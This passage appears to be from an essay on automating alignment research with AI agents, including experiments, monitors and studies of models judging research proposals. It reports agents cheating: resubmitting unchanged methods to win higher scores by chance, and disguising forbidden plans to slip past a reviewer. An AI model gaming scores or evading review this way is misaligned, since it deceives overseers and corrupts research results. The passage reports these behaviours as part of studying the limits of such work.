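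Access to frontier models also matters more. In another experiment, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Only someone inside Anthropic could have done this, because nobody else has the early version. A university without a frontier model to work on would still be limited to studying small models, however many capable agents it had.

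Human judgment is still in short supply. People chose the ten failures, selected the benchmarks and wrote the rules, and the agents did not always follow the rules. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In some, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer.

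A benchmark at least gives everyone something to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, since gone to Resolution, is about research where no such check exists. It warns of systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, so that everyone becomes confident in a solution that does not work. No agent has to be malicious for this to happen. If three independent reviewers each miss 30% of errors, all three miss

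0.3³ = 2.7%

but if they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they may miss close to 30% together. Resolution's plan to automate much of alignment research will have to deal with exactly this.

Current models are not good judges of research plans either. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals and compared the answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. By pure guessing, the standard error on 92 pairs would be

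√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5 percentage points

so 60% is only about two standard errors better than a coin toss. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the model could not search the web, so both might do better with more time. *SoundnessBench* (2026) found that models are too optimistic about whether a research plan's methods are valid.

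*IdeaTaste* (2026) reached a compatible result with more than 90,000 AI-written proposals from six models. The proposals' topics and general methods resembled those of research that people later published, but their specific approaches rarely did. Experts who did not know which proposals were AI-written judged them closest to the human work in presentation and furthest behind it in chance of success. Well-written proposals that are unlikely to work are among the worst a grant program can receive. AISI received more than 800 applications for the Alignment Project. Once agents can write applications for a few dollars each, the next such fund could receive many times that number, and the most valuable thing it buys may be the time of people who can identify the good ones.
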